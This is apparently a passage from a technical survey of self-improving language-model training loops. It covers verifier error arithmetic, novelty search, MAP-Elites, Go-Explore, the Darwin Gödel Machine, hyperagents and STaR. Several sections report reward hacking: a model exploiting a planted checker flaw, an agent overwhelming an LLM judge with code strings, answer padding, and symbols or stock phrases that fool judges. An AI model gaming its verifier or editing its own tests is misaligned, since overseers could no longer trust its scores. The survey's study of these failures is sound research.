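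Majority voting needs no outside information. The model answers a question many times, and its most common answer becomes the label. R-Zero, a system that invents its own training problems, labels them this way. The gains can be small. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026), training on majority answers raised a 2-billion-parameter model's score on one test from 13.17% to 13.99%. An answer that appears once in 10,000 attempts loses the vote to any more common answer, so majority voting discards the rare successes that exploration is supposed to find.

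A model acting as judge can assess work that has no automatic test, such as an essay or a research plan, but it makes more mistakes than an automatic test does. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one such judge produced 33.6% false positives (wrong answers accepted) and 16.2% false negatives (correct answers rejected). A simple rule that compared answers with a key produced no false positives and 10.4% false negatives. Gupta and Joshi also report that single symbols and stock opening phrases, with no answer attached, raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and to 6.0% for OpenAI's o1.

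### Why rare successes are hard to recognise

A verifier that is almost always right can still fill the training data with errors if successes are rare enough. Let p be the chance that an attempt is good, t the chance that the verifier accepts a good attempt, and f the chance that it accepts a bad one. The share of accepted attempts that are good is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 1 attempt in 10,000 is good, and the verifier accepts every good attempt and 1 in 1,000 bad ones. Out of a million attempts, it accepts all 100 good ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 bad ones. Only about 9% of the accepted attempts are good, so the model trains mostly on errors.

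A second check with the same error rate, if its errors are independent of the first check's, would pass only about one of those 1,000 bad attempts. The loop would then keep 100 good attempts and one bad one. The same arithmetic gives these shares for other success rates:

| Attempts that are good | Good share after one check | Good share after two independent checks |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
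| 1 in 100 | 91.0% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.1% | 99.0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 50.0% |

A verifier that works well in ordinary training, where the model often succeeds, may be nearly useless in a search for rare discoveries. If it wrongly accepts more attempts than actually succeed, most of what it keeps will be failures.

How much a second check helps depends on how independent it is of the first. Running the same tests again removes no errors. If the second check shares many of the first one's blind spots and passes 500 of the 1,000 errors, the share of accepted results that are good rises only from 9% to 17%. Language models used as judges do share blind spots. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges together were worth only about two independent votes. Combining different kinds of evidence, such as a simulation and a physical experiment, should help more than adding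 another judge.

Real verifiers also reject good attempts, and may do so most often on the hardest problems. One verifier in the review, working without an answer key, rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. If the verifier in the example rejected good attempts at the 49% rate, the loop would lose 49 of its 100 good attempts, and the share of good attempts among those that pass one check would fall to about 5%.

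A training set made up mostly of errors does not necessarily ruin the model. If the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right, the average training signal is multiplied by t − f, which is 0.999 in the example. The false acceptances are spread over many unrelated bad answers, so their effects largely cancel out over enough attempts. Gupta and Joshi describe a 7-billion-parameter model that rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped for 40% of its training questions. With correct rewards it reached 75.85%. Another model collapsed when only 30% were flipped.

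But a search for a 1-in-10,000 answer doesn't produce many successes to average over, unlike a model that starts with a success rate of about 5%. In a batch of 64 attempts, the verifier in the example has about a 6% chance of accepting a bad attempt, while the batch has only a 0.6% chance of containing a good one. If the only accepted attempt is an error, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 7.9, so training pushes the model hard towards that error.

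*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives corrections for random verifier errors. One correction in effect replaces each reward r with (r − f)/(t − f), where t and f are the rates at which the verifier accepts correct and incorrect attempts. This makes the reward correct on average, but every accepted attempt still gets the same value, so the correction can't distinguish a discovery from a wrongly accepted attempt in the same batch. It also doesn't address errors that the model can learn to cause.

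### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting the verifier's mistakes instead of doing the task well. A model can do this without intending to cheat, because training raises the probability of whatever the verifier accepts. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers planted a flaw in an arithmetic checker so that it accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". After training, the model's first-attempt accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a checker that had no planted flaw. When a planted flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

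Whether a verifier makes the same error across problems matters more than how many errors it makes. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a very small model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For every problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. In one version each problem had a different wrong answer, and in another all 64 problems shared the same one. Before training, 12.8% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. After training with different wrong answers, 2.5% were wrong and the model's accuracy was 97.4%. After training with the shared wrong answer, 16.0% were wrong and accuracy was 84.0%.

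The difference arises because the model uses the same weights for every problem. When the verifier accepts a wrong answer on one problem, that answer becomes more likely on the others too, and when the verifier rejects it, it becomes less likely. By the end of the ten training runs with the shared wrong answer, between 2% and 56% of rewarded answers were wrong. Whether hacking rose or fell from its starting level also depended on the size of the training steps, but shared errors led to more hacking than separate errors at every step size for which training was stable. Li and colleagues also compared two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors, and the resulting accuracy differed by up to 38 points. People who maintain a verifier should therefore start with the mistakes that the model repeats across many problems.

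Wider exploration finds more of these flaws, because the outputs a verifier accepts include both successes and exploits, and a broader search samples more of both. If an exploit has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing per attempt, a batch of 64 attempts will almost certainly miss it, but a run of 25,600 has about a 23% chance of finding it. A novelty bonus adds to the risk because it rewards the model for leaving the familiar kinds of output on which the designers tested the verifier. Once the loop has found an exploit, retraining on it makes it common.

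Program tests can accept incorrect code. An automated attacker searched for incorrect patches that would pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, and found them for 18.4% of sampled tasks in a single attempt and 28.5% when it could keep trying. Verifiers may also get worse as the model improves. One verifier in Gupta and Joshi's review correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% as the model producing them became stronger. They point out that nobody has directly measured how far such fixed tests understate hacking during reinforcement learning.

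*Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent in training learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its actions. The strings overwhelmed the language model judging those actions, and it accepted wrong results. The developers stopped the exploit by adding a general check on style.

In two studies, reward rose much more than the quality of the answers, which the reward curve alone would not have revealed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Their reward rose sharply in both fields, while the score from a stronger panel of judges improved much less and levelled off. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan (2026) built tasks whose true reward they could calculate exactly. With a lenient verifier,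 the model learned to pad its answers. The verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 on 96 test episodes.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the information available during this kind of training is in general not enough to detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts. They propose auditing some of the answers separately and using the results to correct training. The correction makes accepted errors less likely and correct answers more likely, if it outweighs the pressure from the flawed reward. The audit is a second check that the model has not been trained to satisfy, but it could lose that advantage if the loop optimised against it for long enough.

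### Byrnes's argument about unchecked conclusions

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, doubts that a model can replace outside checks with its own judgement. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he argues that open-ended progress requires generating varied ideas, selecting the better ones, and building new ideas on those already selected. Evolution and science involve all three. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, despite receiving no new data.

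Byrnes distinguishes selecting ideas by outside evidence, such as the result of an experiment, from selecting them by what he calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else one knows. AlphaZero could learn chess from its own games because the rules determined who had won. Lean can similarly check proofs in formal mathematics. But people built up mathematics without proof checkers, and nothing like Lean exists for economics, law or military strategy. Mathematicians' discernment also improves as they work, even without outside correction.

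Byrnes claimed that the public models of the time did not have all three ingredients to any significant degree. When scientists refute an idea, they remove it from the next edition of the textbook, but a model that notices its mistake during a conversation keeps the same weights afterwards.

Retraining a model on its conclusions would make them last, but Byrnes expects the model to get worse in the long run if nothing outside it checks them. The model would make some mistakes, training would make it more confident in them, and it would make further mistakes by reasoning from them. For example, if 5% of its conclusions are wrong, the errors are independent, and each new conclusion depends on ten earlier ones, only about 60% of new conclusions rest entirely on correct ones.

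He also argues that lasting accumulation must happen in the weights. In the discussion of his post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he imagines a model trained on data without any linear algebra and then given textbooks on the subject as input. He predicts that it could not extend the subject, because each idea depends on others that it has not absorbed. A commenter replied that the model might write explanations for itself that make later steps easier. Nobody had run the experiment. His objection applies more to systems that only keep notes than to a discovery loop, which does change the weights.

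The most direct way to guard against locked-in mistakes is to use outside checks. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, count a loop with separate verifiers as self-improvement, provided that it runs without continuous human supervision. Formal proof, running the code and physical experiments can all catch mistakes that the model is confident about. Such checks already support machine-written mathematics and systems that test research ideas by executing them.

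Byrnes accepts this for formal mathematics, so the dispute is mainly about how much of innovation such checks can cover. He argues that choosing an experiment and interpreting its result still require discernment. Some scientists make far more lasting progress per measurement than others, which would be hard to explain if outside evidence were the only limit on progress.

### Whether models judge better than they generate

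A model could supply some of that discernment itself if it recognised good answers more reliably than it produced them. Quintin Pope, whose work Byrnes discusses, argues that learning without outside help requires this difference, often called the generation–verification gap. Such a gap is plausible because solving a long problem requires finding a whole sequence of consistent steps, while checking a solution only requires testing the steps already written.

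A model can be much better at checking answers than at producing them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The model accurately told correct routes from incorrect ones, yet it could not generate a single correct route. But it was trained to check routes, and a correct route has an exact definition, so the result doesn't show that a model can recognise a good scientific theory.

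Evidence from harder mathematics is encouraging but less clear. *Hard2Verify* (2025) asked three models to check their own solutions step by step, and compared their verdicts with those of human annotators. On all but a few problems, each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right when solving the problem. This is a low bar, because if 60% of the steps are right, a judge that approves every step will agree with the annotators 60% of the time. The models did better than blind approval, but the comparison does not show that they could reliably find the mistakes that matter to a loop.

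The gap also varies with the task and the models. *Variation in Verification* (2025) used GPT-4o to check the answers of models of different strengths, and found that checking helped weak and medium models most. A loop that keeps the same judge while its generator improves may therefore benefit less from the judge over time. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier study that found no gap on factual questions, though it disputes the conclusion that facts have none. It also cites work that found models were better at generating than verifying on some other tasks. According to one account it describes, repeated self-improvement makes the two abilities converge, so the loop would gradually lose the advantage it learns from.

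### Judging whether a correct result is interesting

Even a perfect verifier of correctness would let the loop fill up with trivia, such as endless new sums of large numbers. Rewarding only results the system can learn from doesn't solve this, because the system can keep learning slight variations of a task it has already mastered.

OMNI, which Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune introduced in 2023, uses a language model to help choose interesting training tasks for an agent in a simulated world. The system looks for tasks on which the agent is making progress, and the language model, which is told what the agent can already do well, picks those that seem worthwhile and new. Zhang and her colleagues reasoned that people write constantly about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on their writing has learned much about what interests them. Agents trained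 this way did better than agents whose tasks were chosen at random or by learning progress alone.

A judge that scores results by human taste may still reject the most valuable discoveries. One trained on earlier Go commentary might well have rejected AlphaGo's Move 37. Stepping stones to later discoveries are especially likely to be rejected, because they look unimportant on their own. Like any judge, it can also give high scores to results that don't deserve them, and there are no correct answers about what is interesting to check its scores against. A partial test is whether later discoveries use the result, but the system has to decide what to keep before that is known.

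### Overseeing discoveries that nobody can predict

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, argue that open-ended systems are inherently hard to oversee. Such systems meet Hughes and colleagues' novelty condition, so a person who approves one today can't foresee everything it will make later. A system for scientific discovery, for example, might eventually produce the recipe for a dangerous virus. Safety tests also go out of date as the system changes, and small early changes can have large effects that are hard to trace. Sheth and colleagues conclude that such a system can't combine safety, speed and novelty, so its developers have to limit at least one.

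The learnability condition partly addresses this concern, because it implies that supervisors who keep studying the system's output won't necessarily fall further and further behind. But they need time to study it, which supports Sheth and colleagues' point about speed.

Unpredictable results aren't necessarily dangerous. Nobody foresaw AlphaGo's best moves, but they could affect only a game of Go. People can restrict what a system can do and examine each result before anyone uses it. They need to check for harm as well as success, because a working recipe for a virus would pass a test for success alone.

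Sheth and colleagues contrast open-ended systems with conventional reinforcement learning, where the reward gives people some idea of what to expect. Most of the loops described here have an explicit reward, so they should be easier to anticipate than a system that pursues novelty alone. But people can predict from the reward only that the score is likely to rise. The *Gaia2* developers knew what their verifier was supposed to reward, but they found out about the strings of code only when the agent began producing them.

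## How an archive of partial successes extends the search

An archive saves partial progress, which makes a rare result much easier to reach. Suppose a result takes five steps, and the system finds each one once in 100 tries. Getting all five right in a single try takes about 10^10 tries on average. If the system saves each step and starts the next tries from there, it needs about 500.

This assumes that the system can recognise each step when it finds it. If it overlooks one of the four intermediate steps, it has to find that step and the next one in the same try. That takes 10,000 tries on average and raises the total to 10,300. If it overlooks all four, the total returns to 10^10. Accepting a false step also does harm, because the error carries into every later step that builds on it.

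Storing too many items slows the search less than overlooking a step does. If only one in ten stored items leads to the next step and the system picks among them at random, each step after the first takes about 1,000 tries, for a total of about 4,100. An archive can therefore reasonably keep many items whose value nobody can judge yet.

### When getting closer to the goal is the wrong test

In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) showed that getting closer to the goal, the obvious sign of a useful step, can be badly misleading. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze in 400 time steps. Six sensors measured the distance to the nearest wall in different directions, and four others indicated where the goal was. The evolutionary algorithm started with simple networks, randomly changed the ones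 that scored best, and gradually added neurons and connections.

One version scored each robot at 300 minus its final distance from the goal. The mazes contained dead ends that led towards the goal. A robot stuck in one of these, 20 units from the goal, would score 280. Another robot might find the start of the real route, which first leads away from the goal, but score only 150 because it stopped 150 units away. Selection would therefore favour the robot in the dead end.

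The other version, novelty search, ignored the goal and rewarded robots for ending up where no robot had ended up before. A robot x received the score

ρ(x) = average distance from x's final position to the 15 nearest final positions

where the comparison covered the current population of 250 robots and a permanent archive of earlier ones. A robot entered the archive if its score exceeded a threshold. The threshold fell when 2,500 evaluations passed without a new entry and rose when more than four robots entered in that time. The first robots ran into nearby walls. Once the archive covered those places, only a robot that stopped somewhere else could score well, so the population spread through the maze and eventually reached the goal.

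Lehman and Stanley ran each version 40 times on two mazes, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run, and added a version that selected robots at random:

| Selection by | Easier maze solved | Average evaluations, easier maze | Harder maze solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Distance to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | not given | 4 of 40 |

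On the harder maze, rewarding progress towards the goal worked no better than selecting at random. Novelty search solved it in 35,109 evaluations on average. On the easier maze, novelty search also found simpler networks, with about 25 connections compared with 67 when progress was rewarded.

Novelty search only has to cover the floor of the maze, not try every possible network, because many different networks bring the robot to the same spot. This advantage shrinks quickly as behaviour gains dimensions. If the designers divide each measurement into ten ranges, two measurements give 100 kinds of behaviour, but ten measurements give ten billion. Lehman and Stanley also point out that novelty search doesn't tend to improve a solution once it has found one, so they suggest handing its best results to an ordinary optimiser.

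### Keeping the best of each kind

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, combines novelty and quality by comparing each solution only with others of its kind. It works as follows:

1. The designers choose a few measurable features, such as a robot's height and mass, and divide each into ranges. The combinations form a grid of cells.
2. The algorithm tests a starting solution and puts it in the cell that matches its features.
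3. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a changed copy of the solution there.
4. It tests the copy and finds the matching cell. The copy moves in if the cell is empty or if it performs better than the present occupant. Otherwise the algorithm discards it.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4.

A tall robot that walks badly stays in the archive until another robot of its size walks better, even if short robots are much faster. A modified copy of it may turn out to be short, and fast enough to take over a cell held by a descendant of short robots. The tall robot was then a stepping stone to a better short one, but a search that kept only the fastest design would have deleted it.

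### Go-Explore and Montezuma's Revenge

Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced Go-Explore in 2019 for video games that agents with novelty bonuses had failed to beat. The best known was Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must collect keys and cross rooms full of traps. Most mistakes are fatal and points are rare, so an early deep-learning agent that played many other Atari games well scored zero.

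Ecoffet and colleagues blamed two weaknesses of novelty bonuses. An agent that has explored the entrances to two corridors and then follows one of them may never go back to the other, because the bonus near its entrance is already gone. And if the agent does try to return to a distant room, the random actions that help it explore can kill it on the way. Go-Explore avoids both problems by remembering places and returning to them before it explores:

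1. It shrinks each screen to a tiny greyscale image, so that similar situations fall into one cell.
2. It chooses a cell from its archive, with a preference for cells it has seldom visited.
3. It returns there by reloading a saved state of the game.
4. It takes random actions from that point.
5. It stores every new cell it reaches, together with the score and the actions that led there. If it reaches a known cell with a higher score, or by a shorter route, it replaces the old record.
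6. When exploration is over, it trains a policy on the best recorded routes, in a version of the game with random disturbances.

The trained policy averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, almost four times the previous best. When the researchers defined cells by hand-picked information such as the character's position, the room and the keys held, the average rose above 650,000. The best score was nearly 18 million, compared with a human record of 1.2 million.

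Retraining (step 6) matters for a discovery loop because a recorded route is a fixed list of actions that fails as soon as the game behaves slightly differently. It turned a route found by luck into a skill that can handle such differences. Reloading a saved state (step 3) works for stored programs and text as well as for games, but nobody can reload a saved state of a laboratory.

### Evolution through Large Models

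In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) combined a MAP-Elites archive with a language model, then retrained models on the archive's contents. They tested this in Sodarace, where a program describes a two-dimensional robot made of point masses and oscillating springs, and a simulator measures how far the robot travels. The language model's training data contained no Sodarace programs.

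Evolving programs had long been difficult because a random change to working code usually breaks it. Lehman and colleagues used a 300-million-parameter model trained on changes to files on GitHub, each paired with a short message describing the change. The system gave the model a program from the archive and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function", and the model predicted an edit. In a preliminary test, they planted five bugs in a short function. The model could fix all five in a single edit, while random changes never did so in 100,000 trials.

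In the main experiment, the archive sorted robots by height, width and mass into a 12 × 12 × 12 grid of 1,728 cells. Each run began with one simple program written by hand and tried 1,024,000 edits. The experiment used four starting programs, with three runs for each. Most of the starting programs led to nearly full grids, though one based on squares filled its grid more slowly because it first had to acquire loops or reusable functions.

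Lehman and colleagues then trained the editing model further on edits whose results had been added to the archive. The retrained model filled more cells with better robots, and a larger share of its edits produced programs that ran. But in preliminary experiments, further rounds of retraining brought diminishing returns. They suggest that giving more weight to the most consequential edits might help, since they had weighted all accepted edits equally.

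The archive also supplied training data for models that write robot programs from scratch. One dataset held 280,000 programs whose robots reached at least half the best performance found for their cell, and a stricter one held the 95,000 that reached 80%. After training on either set, the models could produce robots about as varied and capable as those sampled from the data. This ability depended on earlier training on ordinary code, since a model without that training did worse.

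In the last stage, reinforcement learning taught a model to take a terrain as input and write a suitable robot. It wrote short robots for a low tunnel and different ones for walls and bumpy ground. In most cases these robots matched or beat the best of 1,024 samples from the model before this stage, though sometimes only narrowly. With the stricter dataset, the final models did not clearly beat the best robots already in the data.

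Several of the researchers' choices helped the process. They gave the model an interface that resembled ordinary Python, which made its edits more useful because it could write unfamiliar programs in a familiar language. They left out the robots from one starting program because these moved chaotically and harmed later training. In early trials, the final stage tended to settle on one robot for every terrain, so they selected terrains that no single robot could handle. Some training runs diverged, and the published averages exclude a few of them. Chance also played a part. A rolling wheel that did well on bumpy ground appeared in an early run but never in the final ones.

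The experiment contains every step of a discovery loop except a source of new problems, although it ran only one full round of retraining. Lehman and colleagues did not claim that the loop would continue indefinitely, and they observed that all earlier open-ended systems eventually slow down and stop, including POET, which also invents new terrains.

*Language Model Crossover* (2023) later showed that the method did not need a model trained on edits. It gave ordinary code-writing models several programs from the archive as examples and had them write a similar one. With a 6-billion-parameter model, roughly 30% of the new programs described valid robots, and larger models produced better and more varied ones. AlphaEvolve has since used a language model and an archive in the same way to work on open mathematical problems.

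### The Darwin Gödel Machine

An archive can also store the systems that do the searching. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Practical systems can't produce such proofs, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing. Its system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives it instructions and tools. The agent edits this code to make new agents, which then edit their own code.

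The system lacks the retraining step of a discovery loop. Its language model stays fixed, so it can improve only through better tools, instructions and procedures around the model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues say that an agent could in principle rewrite its own model's training script, but they did not attempt this because of the cost.

Each round begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. The rule favours agents that score well and have few offspring, and it gives every agent some chance. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, a successor to this work, spell out a similar rule. An agent's weight in the draw is

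1/(1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the agent's score between 0 and 1, m is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and n is the number of working offspring it already has. If m is 0.5, an agent that scores 0.5 and has nine offspring gets a weight of 0.05. An agent that scores 0.3 and has none gets 0.12, so the rule is more than twice as likely to pick the weaker agent.

The parent agent examines records of its own attempts at benchmark tasks, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy is then tested on 10 programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the two best is tested on more tasks, for a total of 200. Every agent that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, however low its score.

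After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. A smaller gain on the full benchmark is expected when the search picks its winner by the score on a small set of tasks. The 50.0% on SWE-bench also comes from tasks that helped pick the winner, so it is probably a little too high. One run of the search on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

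Much of the improvement carried over to another benchmark and a newer model. The best agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, almost as many as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The best Polyglot agent transferred less well, raising the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. When the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the starting agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. These gains came from agents learning to view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole, make several attempts at a task, and have a model choose the best attempt.

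Two comparisons test what self-modification and the archive each contribute. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents never worked on their successors. Progress was good at first but soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept only the most recent working agent, and one bad change made all later improvement harder. The full system did better than either of these versions on both benchmarks.

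The family tree of the SWE-bench winner provides more direct evidence of stepping stones. In rounds 4 and 56, its line of descent passed through agents that scored lower than their parents. A search that always built on its best agent would have abandoned this line, though it might still have succeeded by another route.

A low initial score is a poor predictor of what an agent's descendants will achieve, and later systems have tried to measure that potential. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of an agent's clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants.

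### Hyperagents: editing the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that its agents' task, programming, happens to be the skill they need to change their own code. Better scores therefore tend to mean better self-modification. An agent that got better at writing poems would not get better at rewriting itself. The system also uses a fixed prompt, which people wrote for coding tasks, to turn test records into an instruction for the next change.

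Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed this fixed step. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites the program, including the meta agent's own code. The first meta agent gets little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code, the location of earlier results and the number of rounds left. The language model stays fixed here too.

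They ran the system for 100 rounds on two tasks at once. In the first, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted or rejected a research paper. In the second, it writes a reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk forward, and in the final test the agent had to write a reward that would raise the robot's body as high as possible. The scores are medians of five runs on test tasks that the system had not used during the search:

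| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 overstates what the system learned about judging papers. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and an agent that accepted nearly every paper got about half of them right, so the real gain is closer to 20 points than to 71. The version without an archive has a reported score of zero, but its confidence interval runs up to 0.560, so at least one run did learn to give usable answers. The full system still did significantly better than the versions without an archive or with a fixed meta agent. Its lead over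 the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant, so the system roughly matched what people achieved by customising the procedure themselves.

The robot task is a clearer example of discovery. A robot rewarded for standing tall stretches its legs and stays there. The hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted system often got no further than rewards for standing tall.

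Some of the changes concerned the search itself. The meta agents added code to record scores across generations and a memory to store conclusions about the results. In one run, the memory contained notes that generation 55 judged papers most accurately but too harshly, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that a later correction had gone too far, so that the agent accepted 94% of papers. The meta agent used these notes to plan its next change.

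The researchers tested whether such improvements were useful elsewhere by giving evolved hyperagents an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent and let it produce new task agents for 50 rounds. Evolved meta agents raised the test score from 0.0 to 0.630, whereas the original meta agent made no improvement in the median run. Moving only the meta agent to the new task gave 0.620, and moving only the task agent gave 0.100, so it was the procedure for making improvements that carried over. Here too, the starting score of zero came from badly formatted answers, so part of the benefit may come from evolved meta agents being better at noticing and fixing such failures.

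Whether these improvements compound is less certain. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, hyperagents with experience from other tasks reached 0.640 on the grading task and those without it reached 0.610, but the difference was not significant. The earlier experience gave them a faster start, but the experiment doesn't establish that it helped them reach a higher score.

### What an archive cannot see

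An archive preserves only the differences that its designers chose to measure. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that the measure of novelty determines which space the search explores. They compared robots by final position, which also determines whether a robot has solved the maze. If they had counted turns instead, the search could have filled its archive with robots that spun in place for different lengths of time. The Sodarace grid recorded height, width and mass, so a wheel and a walker with the same measurements competed for one cell, and the slower one was discarded even if it was the more promising design. Go-Explore's average score rose about fifteenfold mainly because its designers changed what counted as a new place.

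The measure of quality has the same limitation. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids a fixed grid by keeping every working agent, but it still uses benchmark scores to choose which agents become parents. Under the rule above, with m at 0.5, an agent that scores 0.1 is about 28 times less likely to become a parent than one that scores 0.5 and has the same number of offspring. If a valuable idea first makes an agent much worse at the benchmark, the system will rarely build on it. Replacing hand-picked measures with a language model that judges what is interesting would not remove the problem, because the model can also reject stepping stones.

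Hyperagents partly meet this objection, because a meta agent can read the whole archive with its test results and borrow an idea from an agent that the selection rule would almost never pick. In a separate experiment, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let the system rewrite the selection rule, starting from random choice. In every run it soon arrived at variants of a known method that adds a bonus for options tried less often, and some versions explored more when progress stalled. Averaged over the paper and robot tasks, random selection scored 0.428, the system's own rules 0.491, and the human-designed rule 0.532. None of these differences was statistically significant, so although the system can invent plausible rules, the experiment doesn't show that they work better than random selection.

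The system could not change the tasks or the evaluator in any of the experiments. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept these fixed partly for safety, since an agent that could edit its own test could raise its score by making the test easier. The system can therefore change how it looks for improvements but not what counts as one. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and they suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluation may be the reason.

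## What retraining on successes changes in a model

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its hyperagent successor improved the code around a language model but never changed the model. A discovery loop changes the model by training it on attempts that worked. Researchers disagree about whether this gives the model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

### Training on filtered answers

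Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, gave an early and simple version of such training. They used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten examples of worked reasoning. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. The system discards every attempt that ends in a wrong answer.
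3. For each question the model got wrong, the system reveals the right answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to it. It keeps the attempts that succeed and deletes the hint from them.
4. Training starts afresh from the original model and teaches it to produce all the reasoning and answers kept in this round.
5. The retrained model attempts the questions again, and the process repeats until the scores stop rising.

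GPT-J at first solved fewer than 1% of two-digit additions and almost none with more digits. After 16 rounds of retraining on its successes, it solved 89.5% of additions with up to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a version trained on 10,000 answers without reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it scored 72.5%, about the same as a model 30 times larger trained to answer directly (73.0%).

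Zelikman and colleagues added the hints because the loop otherwise stalled. A question that the model always gets wrong adds nothing to the training set, so progress ends when the model can't solve any new questions. The hints reveal a known answer, so they can't be used on unsolved problems.

The filter also checks only the final answer, so it keeps solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) measured the effect of this on logic puzzles, using the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model. A logic tool guided the model's reasoning. Training on every guided solution with a right answer raised accuracy from 72% to 80% after one round, though some of those solutions still ended in a guess. Training only on solutions whose reasoning the tool had certified raised accuracy to as much as 86%.

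Filtering is closely related to reinforcement learning. The quantity to maximise is the expected number of correct answers,

J = Σ E[correct]

where the sum runs over the questions, E is the average over the model's random attempts, and "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The direction in which the weights should change to increase J, called the policy gradient, is

∇J = Σ E[correct × ∇ log p(attempt | question)]

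The term ∇ log p is the change in the weights that makes an attempt more likely. Each right answer makes the model more likely to repeat that answer, while the term for a wrong answer is multiplied by zero and has no effect. Ordinary training on the correct attempts has the same effect, as long as they come from the current model. STaR only approximates this, since it takes many training steps on each batch and uses the model's most probable attempt instead of random ones. Using the most probable attempt makes the results less noisy but narrows exploration. GRPO also makes wrong answers less likely whenever another attempt in the group succeeds.

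### What filtering can do on a single problem

Suppose a model gives four different answers to one problem, two of them correct. The verifier makes no mistakes, the model makes unlimited attempts, and training reproduces the accepted attempts in exactly the proportions in which they occurred:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | no | 50% | 0% |
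| B | yes | 40% | 99.975% |
| C | no | 9.99% | 0% |
| D | yes | 0.01% | 0.025% |

Training has divided the probability of each correct answer by 0.4001, the total probability of a correct answer before training, so B is still 4,000 times as likely as D. A second round changes nothing, because every attempt already passes. A fifth answer that the model never gave would still have a probability of zero. This effect, called sharpening, makes the model more likely to give correct answers it could already give, without adding new ones.

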